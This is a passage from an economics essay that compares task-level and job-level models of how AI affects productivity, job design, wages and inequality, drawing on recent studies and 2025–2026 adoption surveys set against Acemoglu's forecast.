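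This may be one reason METR's experienced developers, who knew their own code well, were slower with AI. It also makes the total effect larger if machines learn by doing, since a machine can practise a wider range of tasks than any person. Automating two jobs would then have more than twice the effect of automating one.

### One check for several steps

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, divide production into steps that people or AI carry out in a fixed order. When AI does a single step, a worker has to give it instructions and check the result. When AI does several steps in a row, which they call a chain, the worker checks only the result of the last step.

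Suppose an agent at the lettings agency prepares an advertisement in three steps: collecting the facts about the flat, choosing which to feature and writing the text.

| Minutes | Collect facts | Choose features | Write text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All by hand | 10 | 5 | 10 | 25 |
| AI, with a check after each step | 8 | 6 | 8 | 22 |
| Cheaper method for each step | 8 | 5 | 8 | 21 |
| AI does all three, with one check | | | | 12 |

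The agency does better by giving AI all three steps, even though the middle one, choosing the features, takes five minutes by hand and six with AI. Acemoglu's rule would leave that step to the agent, which would break the chain of AI steps and bring back a separate check on the facts.

A chain is less reliable than a single step because every part of it has to go right. Its expected cost is

$$\frac{t_r}{q_\ell\times\cdots\times q_r}$$

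where $t_r$ is the time a worker needs to instruct the AI and check one attempt at the last step, and each $q$ is the chance that AI gets a step right. If an attempt fails, the worker tries again. In the example, writing the text takes eight minutes with AI. If AI gets both earlier steps right two-thirds of the time, those eight minutes become twelve.

Demirer and colleagues give a more extreme example with three steps. AI succeeds at the middle step only 30% of the time, and a person does it much faster. The first step takes 25 units of time by hand, and AI almost always gets it right. The job takes 35.4 units if each step goes to whichever does it in less time, and 15.6 if AI does all three in a chain. AI does the middle step only because that step connects the first step to the final check.

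These savings depend on the last check catching every mistake. The model assumes that workers notice every failed attempt and repeat it until it succeeds. But an agent may not notice that a fluent advertisement mentions a garden the flat doesn't have. The management consultants accepted GPT-4's wrong answers even on a single task, and a longer chain gives workers more chances to miss a mistake. Demirer and colleagues point out that the benefit remains even if a longer chain takes more time to check, as long as each extra step adds less checking time than it would take to do separately.

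### Why the order of steps matters

Two jobs with the same share of exposed tasks can gain very different amounts from AI. Demirer and colleagues compare two arrangements of the same four steps, two that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the two kinds of step alternate, it isn't worth having AI do a chain of consecutive steps, so the firm uses no AI and the work takes 28 units of time. If the two steps AI does fairly well are next to each other, AI does both with one check and the total falls to about 24.

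In a February 2026 draft of the paper, Demirer and colleagues contrast lecturing with tutoring. A lecturer can hand over research, slides and examples to AI in one block before the class. A tutor does similar things between questions to a pupil, so there is no long run of steps to hand over.

They also tested the idea on records of what people use Claude for. Tasks done with AI are next to each other far more often than they would be by chance, and a step is more likely to be done with AI in a workflow where its neighbours are too. Among workflows with the same share of exposed steps, those whose exposed steps are more scattered have a smaller share done with AI. O*NET doesn't record the order in which workers do their tasks, so they used a language model to supply it. The results also hold in a separate catalogue of 13,482 business steps that practitioners had put in order, although matching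 AI use to those steps was imprecise. The tests show where people use AI, but not how much time chains save.

Acemoglu's estimate of 4.6% of GDP could therefore be too high or too low. Some exposed tasks may not be worth giving to AI because they are scattered among unexposed ones, and AI may take over some unexposed tasks because they fall in the middle of a chain of exposed ones.

### Where one job ends and the next begins

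The models so far keep the worker's job fixed, but firms can also change which tasks it includes. Demirer and colleagues model this as a trade-off between wages and handoffs. A worker with a broad job needs many skills and earns a wage that reflects all of them, even while doing tasks that need none of them. If the firm splits the job, each worker needs fewer skills, but someone has to explain the unfinished work to the next person. For example, professors wipe their own boards because, although a cleaner's time is cheaper, finding a cleaner in the middle of a lecture would cost more than it saved.

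Suppose three tasks require skills of 3, 1 and 2 and take 1, 2 and 2 hours. Handing work to another person takes 3 hours after the first task and half an hour after the second, which counts toward the job of the person handing over. A job's cost is its total skill multiplied by its total time. Three separate workers cost 18.5, while giving the first two tasks to one person costs 18, the cheapest arrangement. If AI then takes over the first task and leaves a one-hour check that needs a skill of only 1, three workers cost 10.5 and the combined arrangement costs 11. The firm now splits the job, because the three-hour handover requires a skill of 1 instead of 3.

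AI doesn't always split jobs, because it also makes the skills in a broad job cheaper to combine. It can shorten the handover between workers by summarising what the last person did. Demirer and colleagues conclude that theory can't settle whether jobs will get broader or narrower.

Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, reaches more specific conclusions with a model in which the wage depends on the most expert task in the job. Having an expert do simple tasks wastes expensive time, but anybody else who does them has to reconstruct what the expert knew. If a machine works through standard connections that anyone can use, automating a task splits the job. If using the machine requires somebody who knows the context, the job tends to get wider. AI can also widen jobs without automating anything, if it makes it easier for one person to continue another's work.

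Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, ask what happens when splitting a job is very costly. In a weak bundle, AI can do one task alone while a person does the rest. At the lettings agency, software can write the advertisements because that doesn't require meeting tenants. In a strong bundle, the tasks can't be separated, so AI can only help the person who does them all. For example, an agent who has shown an applicant round a flat may be better at judging the applicant's references.

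A summary of Garicano's talk at Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance lists reasons a bundle of tasks might stay in one job. Workers may have to do the tasks at the same moment, doing one task may teach them about another, or the firm may be able to measure only the combined result. Garicano's example is radiology. Radiologists read scans, but they also talk to patients, advise surgeons and decide hard cases. Hospitals have kept hiring them, although the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton warned in 2016 that AI would displace them.

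Radiology supports the theory less clearly than it first seems to. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* reports that US radiologists earned $520,000 on average in 2025, over 48% more than in 2015, and that reading scans takes up a minority of their time. But it also attributes their success to AI tools doing worse in hospitals than in tests, and to regulators and insurers being reluctant to accept tools that work alone. If both obstacles disappeared, radiology would be a harder test of the theory than it has been so far.

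### Smooth gains and sudden ones

Steady improvements in AI bring steady gains in Acemoglu's model, but most job-level models predict a more uneven path.

| Model | A firm gives a task to AI when | How the gains arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | AI does that task more cheaply | Smoothly, if AI improves smoothly |
| Gans and Goldfarb | The whole job then produces more, or needs no worker | In steps, sometimes with several tasks at once |
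| *Workflows and Automation* | AI can do most of the tasks that teach one another | Little from the first tasks, much more from the last |
| Demirer and colleagues | It fits into a chain that costs less than separate steps | Slowly, with a faster gain after each reorganisation |
| Gans | The machine's advantage outweighs the cost of redrawing jobs | Smoothly, with jumps when the number of jobs changes |

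Demirer and colleagues illustrate the uneven path with two steps that together take 14 units of time by hand. One step is easy for AI and the other is very hard. They measure the quality of AI on a scale from 0 to 1. Below 0.5, the firm doesn't use AI. Between 0.5 and about 0.92, it uses AI only for the easy step, and the total time falls from 14 to a little over 10. The technology doesn't change abruptly at 0.92, but chaining both steps becomes worthwhile there, and the small remaining improvement in quality cuts the time from about 10 to 4.

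This is one possible explanation for the J-shaped path that Acemoglu cites as a reason for caution. It also weakens the case for projecting early results forward, since savings measured before a firm reorganises are a poor guide to savings afterwards. The models can't show when firms will reach such a threshold, or whether they will reach one for most jobs within the decade.

Gans's model gives some support to the smoother view. When technology improves steadily, tasks move noticeably between jobs, but the firm saves very little by moving them. Firms had already drawn the boundaries between jobs where costs were lowest, so a small shift hardly changes the cost. For the same reason, moving labour added only 0.04 percentage points to GDP in the economy of clerks and hands-on workers. Larger savings require a larger change, such as removing a whole job or adopting a machine that anyone can connect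 to.

### What happens to pay

The O-ring example can show why a worker's pay might rise and then collapse. Suppose output of 1 sells for £100, so the worker who produced 0.25 alone brought in £25 and earned all of it. A machine costs £5 per task. The firm can keep the worker on one task and use a machine for the other, or use machines for both. The table shows what the firm has left after paying for the machines, and the most it would pay the worker before switching to machines alone.

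| Quality of the machine | Worker and one machine | Two machines, no worker | Most the firm would pay the worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | £35 | £6 | £29 |
| 0.5 | £45 | £15 | £30 |
| 0.7 | £65 | £39 | £26 |
| 0.8 | £75 | £54 | £21 |

Pay can rise from £25 to as much as £30 while the machine is good enough to help but not to work alone. If the worker can earn £25 elsewhere, the job disappears when the machine's quality passes about 0.72. By then the worker is producing nearly three times as much as at the start. A reader's comment under *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* warns that office workers may likewise become more and more valuable and then suddenly lose that value.

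The example keeps the price of the product fixed, which is reasonable for one firm but not for a whole occupation. The essay in Imas's newsletter stresses that customers may not buy much more of a product when its price falls. If output per worker rises by 60%, as in the two-task example, and competition passes the whole saving on to customers, the price falls by 37.5%. With an elasticity of demand of 0.5, sales rise by about 26% and the occupation needs 21% fewer workers. With an elasticity of 2, sales rise by 156% and the occupation needs 60% more workers. Garicano and colleagues also find that AI replaces workers in weak bundles when demand responds little enough to price.

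In Acemoglu's model, workers who become more productive can earn less if demand for their tasks grows little as those tasks get cheaper. The job-level models include this effect and another that can raise pay, because workers who can concentrate on fewer tasks do them better. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that adding up a job's exposed tasks overstates how many workers AI will displace. They show this for jobs in which the qualities of the tasks multiply together to determine output, and the result holds only as long as some tasks still need a person.

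The effect on pay also depends on which tasks AI takes. In Gans's model, pay depends on the most expert task left in the job. If AI takes the simple tasks, the expert's pay holds up, as in Autor's example of accounting. If it takes the expert task, pay falls, but more people can do the work. EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent* points out that wages and employment can then move in opposite directions. Autor's example is ride-hailing, which still needs drivers but no longer needs them to know the way.

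Gans finds that a strong bundle can preserve a top job while eliminating the less expert role that used to do the automated task. For example, a solicitor might still handle a whole case, with AI drafting the letters, while the assistant who used to draft them loses their job. Demirer and colleagues' chains can have a similar effect, because the worker who oversees a chain needs only enough skill to check its last step, and pay in their model depends on skill.

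If firms change which tasks make up the jobs more exposed to AI, it is harder to learn about AI's effect on wages by comparing those jobs with less exposed ones, because the comparison mixes the effect of automation with the effect of changing the jobs. Gans shows that the resulting error can go in either direction, depending on whether exposed jobs are splitting or widening.

### When the task model gives the same answer

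Under some conditions, these links between tasks don't change the result for the economy as a whole. In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) model firms made up of people and AI agents with different skills, whose output depends on who is in the firm and how large it is. They show that the task model is a special case of theirs. If firms assign people and machines to tasks in the best possible way, and doubling a firm's size exactly doubles its output, then output, wages and the division of tasks are the same as in the task model, however workers are grouped into firms.

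All three researchers were at Google DeepMind. Acemoglu has worried, according to Digital Today, that research by AI companies could favour their interests. But this result is favourable to his model, and readers can check it from the proof.

The O-ring example breaks the second condition, because a worker with twice as much time for both tasks would do each at twice the quality and produce four times the output. If output were the square root of the product instead, twice the time would give twice the output, as the task model requires. The same machine would then raise output from 0.5 to 0.63, an increase of 26% instead of 60%. The worker would still gain from concentrating on one task, because labour freed from one task also goes to others in Acemoglu's model. But more than half of the 60% increase comes from assuming that output is the product of the two qualities rather than its square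 root.

Demirer and colleagues reach a related conclusion by adding up many firms. Each firm in their model needs all its steps in fixed proportions, but firms differ in how well they use AI. Under additional assumptions, including that all firms organise work in the same way, the economy as a whole behaves like one with an elasticity of substitution below 1, much like the one in Acemoglu's model. They say the two kinds of model are "not in competition". But economists can't recover the details of how firms arrange their work from national statistics, because those details are lost when firms are added together.

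The objection doesn't invalidate Hulten's formula either, because the formula doesn't require researchers to measure the cost saving one task at a time. The problem is Acemoglu's inputs, which come from ratings of single tasks and experiments on fairly short pieces of work. In the advertisement example, adding up the savings from the cheaper method for each step gives four minutes out of 25, or 16%, whereas the chain saves 52%. If the saving on all the work in Acemoglu's forecast were 52% instead of 27%, the TFP gain would be about 1.3%.

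The saving from AI can also be smaller when measured over the whole job. In the Alibaba trial, AI saved far more on the step it helped with than on the chat as a whole. The links between tasks are therefore a reason to doubt the size of Acemoglu's estimate, but not a reason to raise it.

Outside the special case, employment can change abruptly instead of gradually as tasks shift to AI. In one of Imas and colleagues' examples, twelve specialists work in firms without AI, and each firm combines people who are good at coding with people who are good at writing. As AI agents get better at working together, all twelve specialists stay employed until firms made up only of AI can produce more cheaply, and then none are. In another example, people and AI work in the same firm, which gradually replaces its specialists as AI gets better at their tasks.

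In the model of Imas and colleagues, a worker's pay also depends on who they work with. Coders earn 1.49 in the model's units when they can work only with other coders, and 4.13 when they can also work with writers, although they are no better at coding. A change in which people and machines work together can therefore outweigh or even reverse the direct effect of AI on a worker's tasks. The researchers stress that these results follow from their assumptions and are not forecasts.

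### Thirty tasks in one job

Acemoglu himself relies on the structure of jobs when he argues that AI agents will not replace most workers. According to Digital Today's account of his May 2026 interview, he thinks agents are better seen as tools for particular tasks than as replacements for whole jobs. His example is an X-ray technician, who handles 30 tasks, from organising patients' histories to storing mammography images. People move easily between the formats, databases and ways of working that these tasks require. If agents can't do the same, he argues, many jobs will be safe from them.

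This argument requires a job-level model, because the number of other tasks in a job makes no difference in Acemoglu's own model. The job-level models support only part of the argument.

In these models, a job with many tasks is harder to eliminate. The essay in Imas's newsletter gives the example of a job with 20 tasks, where automating one leaves 19 that still need a person, while automating the only task of a one-task job eliminates the job. It concludes that long-haul truck drivers, who mostly drive, are at greater risk of losing their jobs than management consultants, although consultants score higher for exposure to AI. A firm that spends $10 million to automate a job's last remaining task saves the whole wage, but it saves far less if it spends the same amount to automate one task out of 20.

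A hospital can still need fewer technicians without fully replacing any of them. If AI did a third of their work and the number of scans stayed the same, six technicians could do what nine did before. The variety of their tasks prevents this only if passing the remaining tasks to somebody else is costly, which is Garicano and colleagues' condition for a strong bundle. A list of 30 tasks doesn't show whether this condition holds. Each task that AI takes over also increases the incentive to automate the rest.

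Acemoglu's doubt about agents' flexibility is also a claim about the technology, and it may not stay true. Imas and colleagues cite some support for it. In tests published in 2025, teams of AI agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks, often because they lost information when one agent passed work to another. In September 2026, OpenAI's Noam Brown credited cooperation between agents with less than a tenth of recent breakthroughs and attributed the rest to single agents that can work on a problem for a long time. This is evidence that agents work poorly in teams, but replacing the technician would require something closer to a single agent that can work alone through a long series of steps.

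## Estimates that start from jobs and workers' skills

Most job-level models use invented numbers, but economists have fitted some to records of real jobs and careers. The fitted models' results differ from Acemoglu's mainly because the models treat skill differently. In his forecast, a group of workers that loses 5% of its tasks suffers the same direct loss no matter which tasks it loses. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) shows that the kind of task matters as well as the number.

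They compare two US occupations that computers transformed. Accounting clerks used to spend much of their time recording transactions and reconciling bank statements. Inventory clerks checked stock against specifications, compiled inventories and computed prices. Software could do much of this routine work, so a count of exposed tasks would predict similar results for both occupations. Instead, pay and employment moved in opposite directions in the two occupations.

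| | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks, number | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −31% |
| Accounting clerks, real hourly pay | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Inventory clerks, number | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | +175% |
| Inventory clerks, real hourly pay | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

### Which tasks the machine takes

Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to the tasks that computers left for workers. Accounting clerks still had to solve problems and make decisions that require training, while inventory clerks were left mostly with counting, stocking and weighing.

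In their model, a worker's expertise sets the hardest task they can do, and they can do every easier one. The model also treats a job as a bundle of tasks, and each worker must do all the ones that machines don't. Most professionals, for example, file their own expense claims, because only the traveller knows what each cost was for. Expertise therefore raises pay and keeps people with less of it out of the job.

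If a machine takes over a job's expert tasks, people who could not do those tasks can enter the job, so employment rises and pay falls. If it takes over the easy tasks, workers spend more of their time on work that few people can do, so pay rises and employment falls.

A count of exposed tasks can't distinguish jobs that automation makes harder from jobs it makes easier. Suppose a bookkeeper and a stock clerk each have ten tasks of equal length, and AI can do four of them. On a difficulty scale from 0 to 10, the bookkeeper's four exposed tasks each score 2 and the other six each score 6. The stock clerk's four exposed tasks each score 6 and the other six each score 2. Both jobs are 40% exposed. If AI takes over the exposed tasks, the average difficulty of the remaining work rises from 4.4 to 6 for the bookkeeper and falls from 3.6 to 2 for the stock clerk.

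To test the idea on the whole economy, Autor and Thompson used the words in official task descriptions to measure how much expertise a task requires. They treated rare words that appear mainly in one field, such as engineering or plumbing, as a sign of specialised work, and occupations with more of these words do tend to pay more. They then compared the government's list of tasks for each occupation in 1977 with the O*NET list of 2018. The two lists rarely describe the same task in the same words, so they used software to compare the descriptions by meaning, and counted a task as removed if the later list had nothing close to it.

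Autor and Thompson studied 303 occupations. Occupations that lost expert tasks or gained inexpert ones saw their pay fall relative to other occupations and their employment rise. Relative pay rose and employment fell where the opposite happened. The number of tasks had a separate effect. Occupations that gained tasks employed more people and paid more, while those that lost tasks employed fewer people, although their pay did not fall. Autor and Thompson conclude that a change in the number of tasks shifts demand for an occupation's workers, while a change in expertise shifts the supply of people who can do the work.

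Jobs gain and lose tasks for many reasons besides automation, so Autor and Thompson also calculated how each occupation's average expertise would have changed if it had simply lost all the routine tasks it had in 1977. This calculation predicted the changes in expertise and pay over the next four decades, and pay responded about as strongly to gains in expertise as to losses. It also helps explain why pay in routine jobs did not consistently fall even though employment in those jobs shrank across the rich countries.

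The explanation for employment is less convincing than the one for pay. If a job's hardest task stays the same, everyone who could do the job before still can, so it isn't obvious why fewer people would qualify. Autor and Thompson acknowledge a plausible alternative, that customers did not want much more bookkeeping once it became cheap. Their model rules this out by assuming an elasticity of substitution above 1 between occupations, whereas Acemoglu uses 0.5 between tasks. Weak demand would explain why there are fewer accounting clerks, but not why they earn more, unless the lowest-paid clerks were the ones who left.

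This doesn't overturn Acemoglu's method, because occupations that stood to lose more routine tasks did see lower pay, separately from the effect of expertise. But it does weaken his forecast of who loses from AI. He expects slightly lower wages for some women without degrees, many of whom do office work. Autor and Thompson's results suggest that if AI takes over the easy parts of their jobs, fewer of these women would keep them, but those who do could earn more.

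Expertise also matters for the new tasks that Acemoglu leaves out of his forecast. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, find that new kinds of work create new kinds of expertise, for which employers pay a premium. They think this helps to explain why labour's share of income held up through decades of automation.

### Job postings since ChatGPT

The economists Bouke Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey looked for the same pattern in the effects of AI, using hundreds of millions of job postings in 39 countries from before and after the release of ChatGPT. Postings fell by 6.1% on average in occupations with many tasks exposed to AI, according to King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026).

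They measured exposure using the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, then separated occupations in which AI can do the harder tasks from those in which it can do the easier ones. When two jobs had the same number of exposed tasks, pay rose in the job whose easier tasks were exposed relative to the job whose harder tasks were. Klein Teeselink called this early evidence in an interview with Singh (2026), *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work*. Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, describe the wage gain as slight over two and a half years.

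The university's examples are a human resources specialist and a junior software engineer. AI takes over the specialist's paperwork, so the remaining work is difficult conversations with staff, which fewer people can handle. It takes over demanding parts of the junior engineer's work, so the job no longer needs such scarce skills.

Lund and colleagues report that only automation that lowers the expertise a job requires predicts stagnating wages and job losses. The wage result fits Autor and Thompson's theory, but the job losses don't, because in that theory employment in those jobs should grow as more people become able to do them.

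Timing could account for the conflict. A firm can stop advertising a job in a week, but people newly able to do the job need time to realize it. Autor and Thompson measured changes over about four decades, while the postings cover less than three years after ChatGPT. Also, a job that becomes easier employs more people only if customers buy enough more of what it produces. Klein Teeselink told Singh that economists know little about which jobs meet that condition.

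Employers' caution may also explain some of the fall in postings. The fall was larger in countries with strict employment protection, and King's College London suggests that firms there hesitate to hire people they might not be able to dismiss if AI later does the work. This evidence is weak because it covers only 39 countries. But if caution is the main cause, the fall in postings is poor evidence of what AI can already do.

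### Winners and losers in the same job

Autor and Thompson measure the average pay of an occupation, which can rise while many of the people in it lose pay. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, look at individual workers. In their model, each person has a separate level of skill for each kind of task and chooses the occupation that best rewards their mix of skills. When AI takes over one kind of task, everyone in the job spends more time on the others, which changes who is paid well in that job.

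Suppose an office job is 70% processing information and 30% dealing with customers, and AI takes over enough of the processing to reverse those shares. Each worker's hourly pay is the average value of an hour of their work at each task, weighted by the time they spend on it. The example leaves out any gain that the whole occupation shares.

| Worker | An hour of processing | An hour with customers | Pay in another job | Pay before AI | Pay after AI |
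|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | £30 | £14 | £20 | £25.20 (office) | £20.00 (other job) |
| Ben | £14 | £30 | £18 | £18.80 (office) | £25.20 (office) |
| Carla | £8 | £34 | £19 | £19.00 (other job) | £26.20 (office) |

Average pay in the office rises by 17%, from £22.00 to £25.70. But Anna, the better paid of the two original workers, has lost a fifth of her income, and part of the rise comes from Carla taking her place.

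To quantify this, Freund and Mann needed to know how good people are at many kinds of tasks, including those they don't do at work. They grouped about 19,000 O*NET tasks into 38 types and used a language model to estimate how workers in each occupation divide their time among them. Workers spend more than half their time on one type in only 2% of occupations. Freund and Mann then estimated people's skills from a survey that has followed a group of Americans since 1979, when the participants were teenagers and young adults.

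The estimates of workers' skills come from their pay and the jobs they chose. If someone has worked as a software engineer and as an economist, their pay as an engineer shows how well they code, and their pay as an economist then shows how well they write. If they have only worked as an economist, that choice suggests they don't code well enough for engineering to pay more.

With these estimates, Freund and Mann simulated what happens when language models automate the tasks that Eloundou and colleagues rated as most exposed. Most of these tasks involve processing information and are common in office and administrative jobs. In the simulation, people who chose such jobs because they were good at processing information leave them and lose a lot of income. Those who are better at serving customers or coordinating colleagues stay and earn more. The largest gains go to people like Carla, who had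 avoided these jobs because of the tasks that AI now does.

Average pay in the most exposed occupations rises, largely because different people hold the jobs. Freund and Mann find that this makes average pay a worse guide to the effects of AI than to those of industrial robots, because people's skills differ more in the tasks language models can do. Some of the 39% rise in accounting clerks' pay may also reflect which clerks left.

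Freund and Mann keep the price of each occupation's output fixed to isolate the effect of the change in tasks. If thousands of people like Carla moved into office work, the price of its output would fall, and so would their gains. The results therefore show how AI's effects might differ between workers, but don't forecast the average wage.

Large differences within an occupation are compatible with Acemoglu's finding that inequality hardly changes, because he compares the average pay of demographic groups. Anna and Carla could easily belong to the same group, and then most of one's loss and the other's gain would cancel out in its average.

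### AI that makes a task easier

Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, also give workers several skills, but they let prices adjust across the whole economy and let people learn on the job. Their main departure from Acemoglu is in what AI can do to a task. A worker's output in a task is

$$y = \ell\,\gamma\,f(h, r) + \phi\,k$$

where $\ell$ is the share of the worker's time spent on the task, $\gamma$ is how productive people are at it, $k$ is the capital used and $\phi$ is how productive that capital is. The capital term applies only to tasks that machines can do. The function $f$ measures how well the worker's skills, $h$, match the skills that the task requires, $r$.

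AI can raise $\gamma$, the task complementarity in Acemoglu's model, or extend the capital term to more tasks, which is automation. Althoff and Reichardt add a channel they call simplification, in which AI lowers $r$, the skill the task requires.

A hypothetical example shows why it matters for inequality whether AI raises workers' productivity or lowers the skill a task requires. Suppose a fully qualified worker produces 10 units an hour and each missing point of skill reduces output by one unit. On a task that requires a skill of 8, a worker with a skill of 8 produces 10 units and a worker with a skill of 4 produces 6. If AI makes both 20% more productive, they produce 12 and 7.2 units, and the more skilled worker still produces 67% more. If AI instead lowers the required skill to 6, they produce 10 and 8 units, and the difference falls to 25%.

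Althoff and Reichardt estimated the model from the same long-running survey that Freund and Mann used, with five skills for each worker. They had several language models rate how far AI could speed up, automate or simplify each task if AI progressed slowly, moderately or rapidly. The ratings agree with independent expert assessments, productivity experiments and changes in the skills listed in job postings.

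Inequality falls and average wages rise in all three scenarios. In the moderate one, average wages rise by 28%, and the 90–10 ratio, which divides pay at the 90th percentile by pay at the 10th, falls by 24%. A ratio of 5, for example, would fall to 3.8.

Most skills lose value. Verbal skills lose the most, while manual and mathematical skills keep much of their value. Among university subjects, this favours engineering and architecture over law, political science and philosophy. Administrative occupations shrink, and construction and manufacturing become more important. The occupations that gain the most workers are often those whose relative wages fall the most, as Autor and Thompson's theory predicts.

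Workers also learn less when AI simplifies their tasks, because people build skills by doing work that challenges them. Average skill falls over time, which reduces the growth that AI would otherwise bring.

These results assume that every worker uses AI. Althoff and Reichardt also estimate adoption costs from who uses AI now, and these costs are highest for less-skilled workers. When they add them, the 90–10 ratio still falls by 15%, but the gain in average wages shrinks from 28% to 0.3%. The average wage gain therefore depends almost entirely on how widely AI spreads. Because average wages barely change, much of the remaining fall in inequality probably comes from lower pay for better-paid workers.

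### Where the opposite result on inequality comes from

Althoff and Reichardt's forecast for inequality differs from Acemoglu's because it includes simplification, in which AI lets lower-skill workers compete for jobs that used to be out of reach. This narrows the wage gap in their model. Automation and task complementarity have only small effects on the distribution of wages, close to Acemoglu's result. In Acemoglu's forecast, AI takes tasks away from groups of workers but never enables a group to do work it could not do before.

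The disagreement about average wages has other causes. Althoff and Reichardt assume that machines do every automatable task more cheaply than people. Acemoglu expects AI to be profitable on much less work within the decade, and to reduce costs only slightly on that work.

The evidence for simplification comes mainly from experiments in which weaker workers gained most from AI, including the customer-service study and Noy and Zhang's writing experiment. These are good studies, but they support a narrower claim than the model needs. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues classify more than 70% of the experiments as tests of simple, well-defined tasks. On complex tasks, some studies find larger gains for less-skilled workers and others for more-skilled workers.

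Some of the gains on simple tasks may come from automation rather than simplification. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that workers may be handing in the AI's answer unchanged, as many participants given ChatGPT did in the writing experiment. The AI has then done the task, and an employer has little reason to pay a less-skilled person more for passing the answer on.

The experiments also studied people who were already doing the work. For inequality to fall across the economy, outsiders have to get into better-paid jobs. The history of inventory clerks suggests that this can happen, since their number almost tripled as the expert part of the job was removed. Althoff and Reichardt describe Autor and Thompson's finding as an indirect form of simplification. So far, the job postings show the lower pay expected in jobs that simplification opens up, but no growth in hiring for them.

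Other early evidence points towards wider gaps between workers. *AI in Demand* (Storm, Gonschor and Schmidt, 2025) combines German job vacancies with administrative records for 2017 to 2023 and finds that expert workers gained from AI while non-experts often lost. Most of that period came before ChatGPT, so the study mainly concerns older kinds of AI. Klein Teeselink also expects inequality to rise at first, because in his experience the highest earners are the ones who make full use of the new tools.

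Simplification could therefore plausibly matter over decades, and Acemoglu's forecast does not include it. The 24% fall in the 90–10 ratio is much less certain, because it depends on language models' ratings of how much AI will lower the skill each task requires, and nobody has yet measured that effect across the economy. The table shows how each study treats skills and what it finds for wages.

| Study | Unit of analysis | Treatment of skills | Average wages | Inequality |
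|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Tasks, with results for 500 demographic groups | Each group has its own strengths, which AI does not change | Up about 1% over ten years | Almost unchanged between groups; capital gains relative to labour |
| Autor and Thompson | 303 US occupations, 1980 to 2018 | One ladder of expertise; a worker must be able to do every task left in the job | No forecast; an occupation's relative pay rises if it loses easy tasks and falls if it loses expert ones | No forecast; depends on which tasks machines take |
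| Klein Teeselink and Carey | Occupations in job postings from 39 countries | Exposed tasks are either the harder or the easier part of a job | No forecast; pay does worse where AI can do the harder tasks | No forecast |
| Freund and Mann | Workers within occupations | A separate skill for each of 38 types of task | No economy-wide forecast; average pay rises in the most exposed occupations | Large gains and losses inside the same occupation |
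| Althoff and Reichardt | Workers over their careers | Five skills that grow with practice; AI lowers the skill a task requires | Up 28% in the moderate scenario, or 0.3% with adoption costs | 90–10 ratio falls 24%, or 15% with adoption costs |

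## What surveys, payroll records and national accounts show so far

Acemoglu's ten-year forecast runs from about 2024 to 2034, so by late 2026 roughly a quarter of that period has passed. If the effects he predicts arrived at a steady pace, TFP would now be about 0.17% higher than without AI, the average wage about 0.25% higher and the capital share less than a tenth of a percentage point higher. National statistics can't detect changes that small, so they can't confirm his forecast, but they could show that it is much too low. Surveys and payroll records can test some of its inputs directly.

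### How many firms and workers use AI

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks about 200,000 businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. According to Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026), 3.7% said yes in September 2023 and about 10% by late 2025. In November 2025 the bureau broadened the question from AI used in producing goods and services to AI used in any business function, and the share rose to about 18%. With the new wording, it reached 24.6% in late September and early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the survey by the consultancy Kent Applied.

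Firms adopted AI slightly faster than they had planned. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between December 2025 and May 2026, 20% to 23% of businesses expected to be using AI within six months. This weakens one of Acemoglu's reasons for calling 0.66% an upper bound, which was that only a tiny share of firms had invested in AI in 2019.

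The share of firms that use AI is a poor measure of how much work involves it. A firm that uses a chatbot only for marketing counts the same as one that uses AI everywhere, and most firms are small. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but weighting firms by number of employees raises the figure to 32%. By October 2026, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*).

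*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher rate. In its survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia, 69% of the firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for only 1.5 hours a week on average. Surveys of workers also find that many use AI but few use it heavily. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports that 41% of American workers used generative AI at work in November 2025, but only about 13% of working-age adults used it every day.

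### Hours saved and the 4.6%

Acemoglu's formula depends on the share of work that AI affects and the saving on that work. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming collect data on both for generative AI in a quarterly survey of a representative sample of working-age Americans. People who used AI for their job in the previous week report how many more hours the same work would have taken without it, and non-users count as saving no time.

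The St. Louis Fed's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that 39.2% of workers had used generative AI for work in the past week in the second quarter of 2026, up from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024. They used it in 6.3% of all work hours and saved 2.2% of all hours. If the savings came from those assisted hours, the same work would have taken 8.5% of all hours without AI (6.3 plus 2.2), so AI cut the time it took by about 26%.

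| | Acemoglu's forecast for ten years | Workers' reports, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Work done with AI | 4.6% | About 8.5% |
| Time saved on that work | 27% | About 26% |
| Share of all labour saved | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| TFP gain, with labour at 53.5% of costs | 0.66% | About 1.2% |

Workers report almost exactly the saving from AI that Acemoglu uses, but they also report already doing nearly twice as much work with AI as he expects for the whole decade. That amount is roughly halfway between Korinek and colleagues' modest and substantial scenarios for 2030, in which people do 4% and 12% of work with AI. If the reports are accurate and the saved time goes into extra output, the economy has already passed Acemoglu's forecast.

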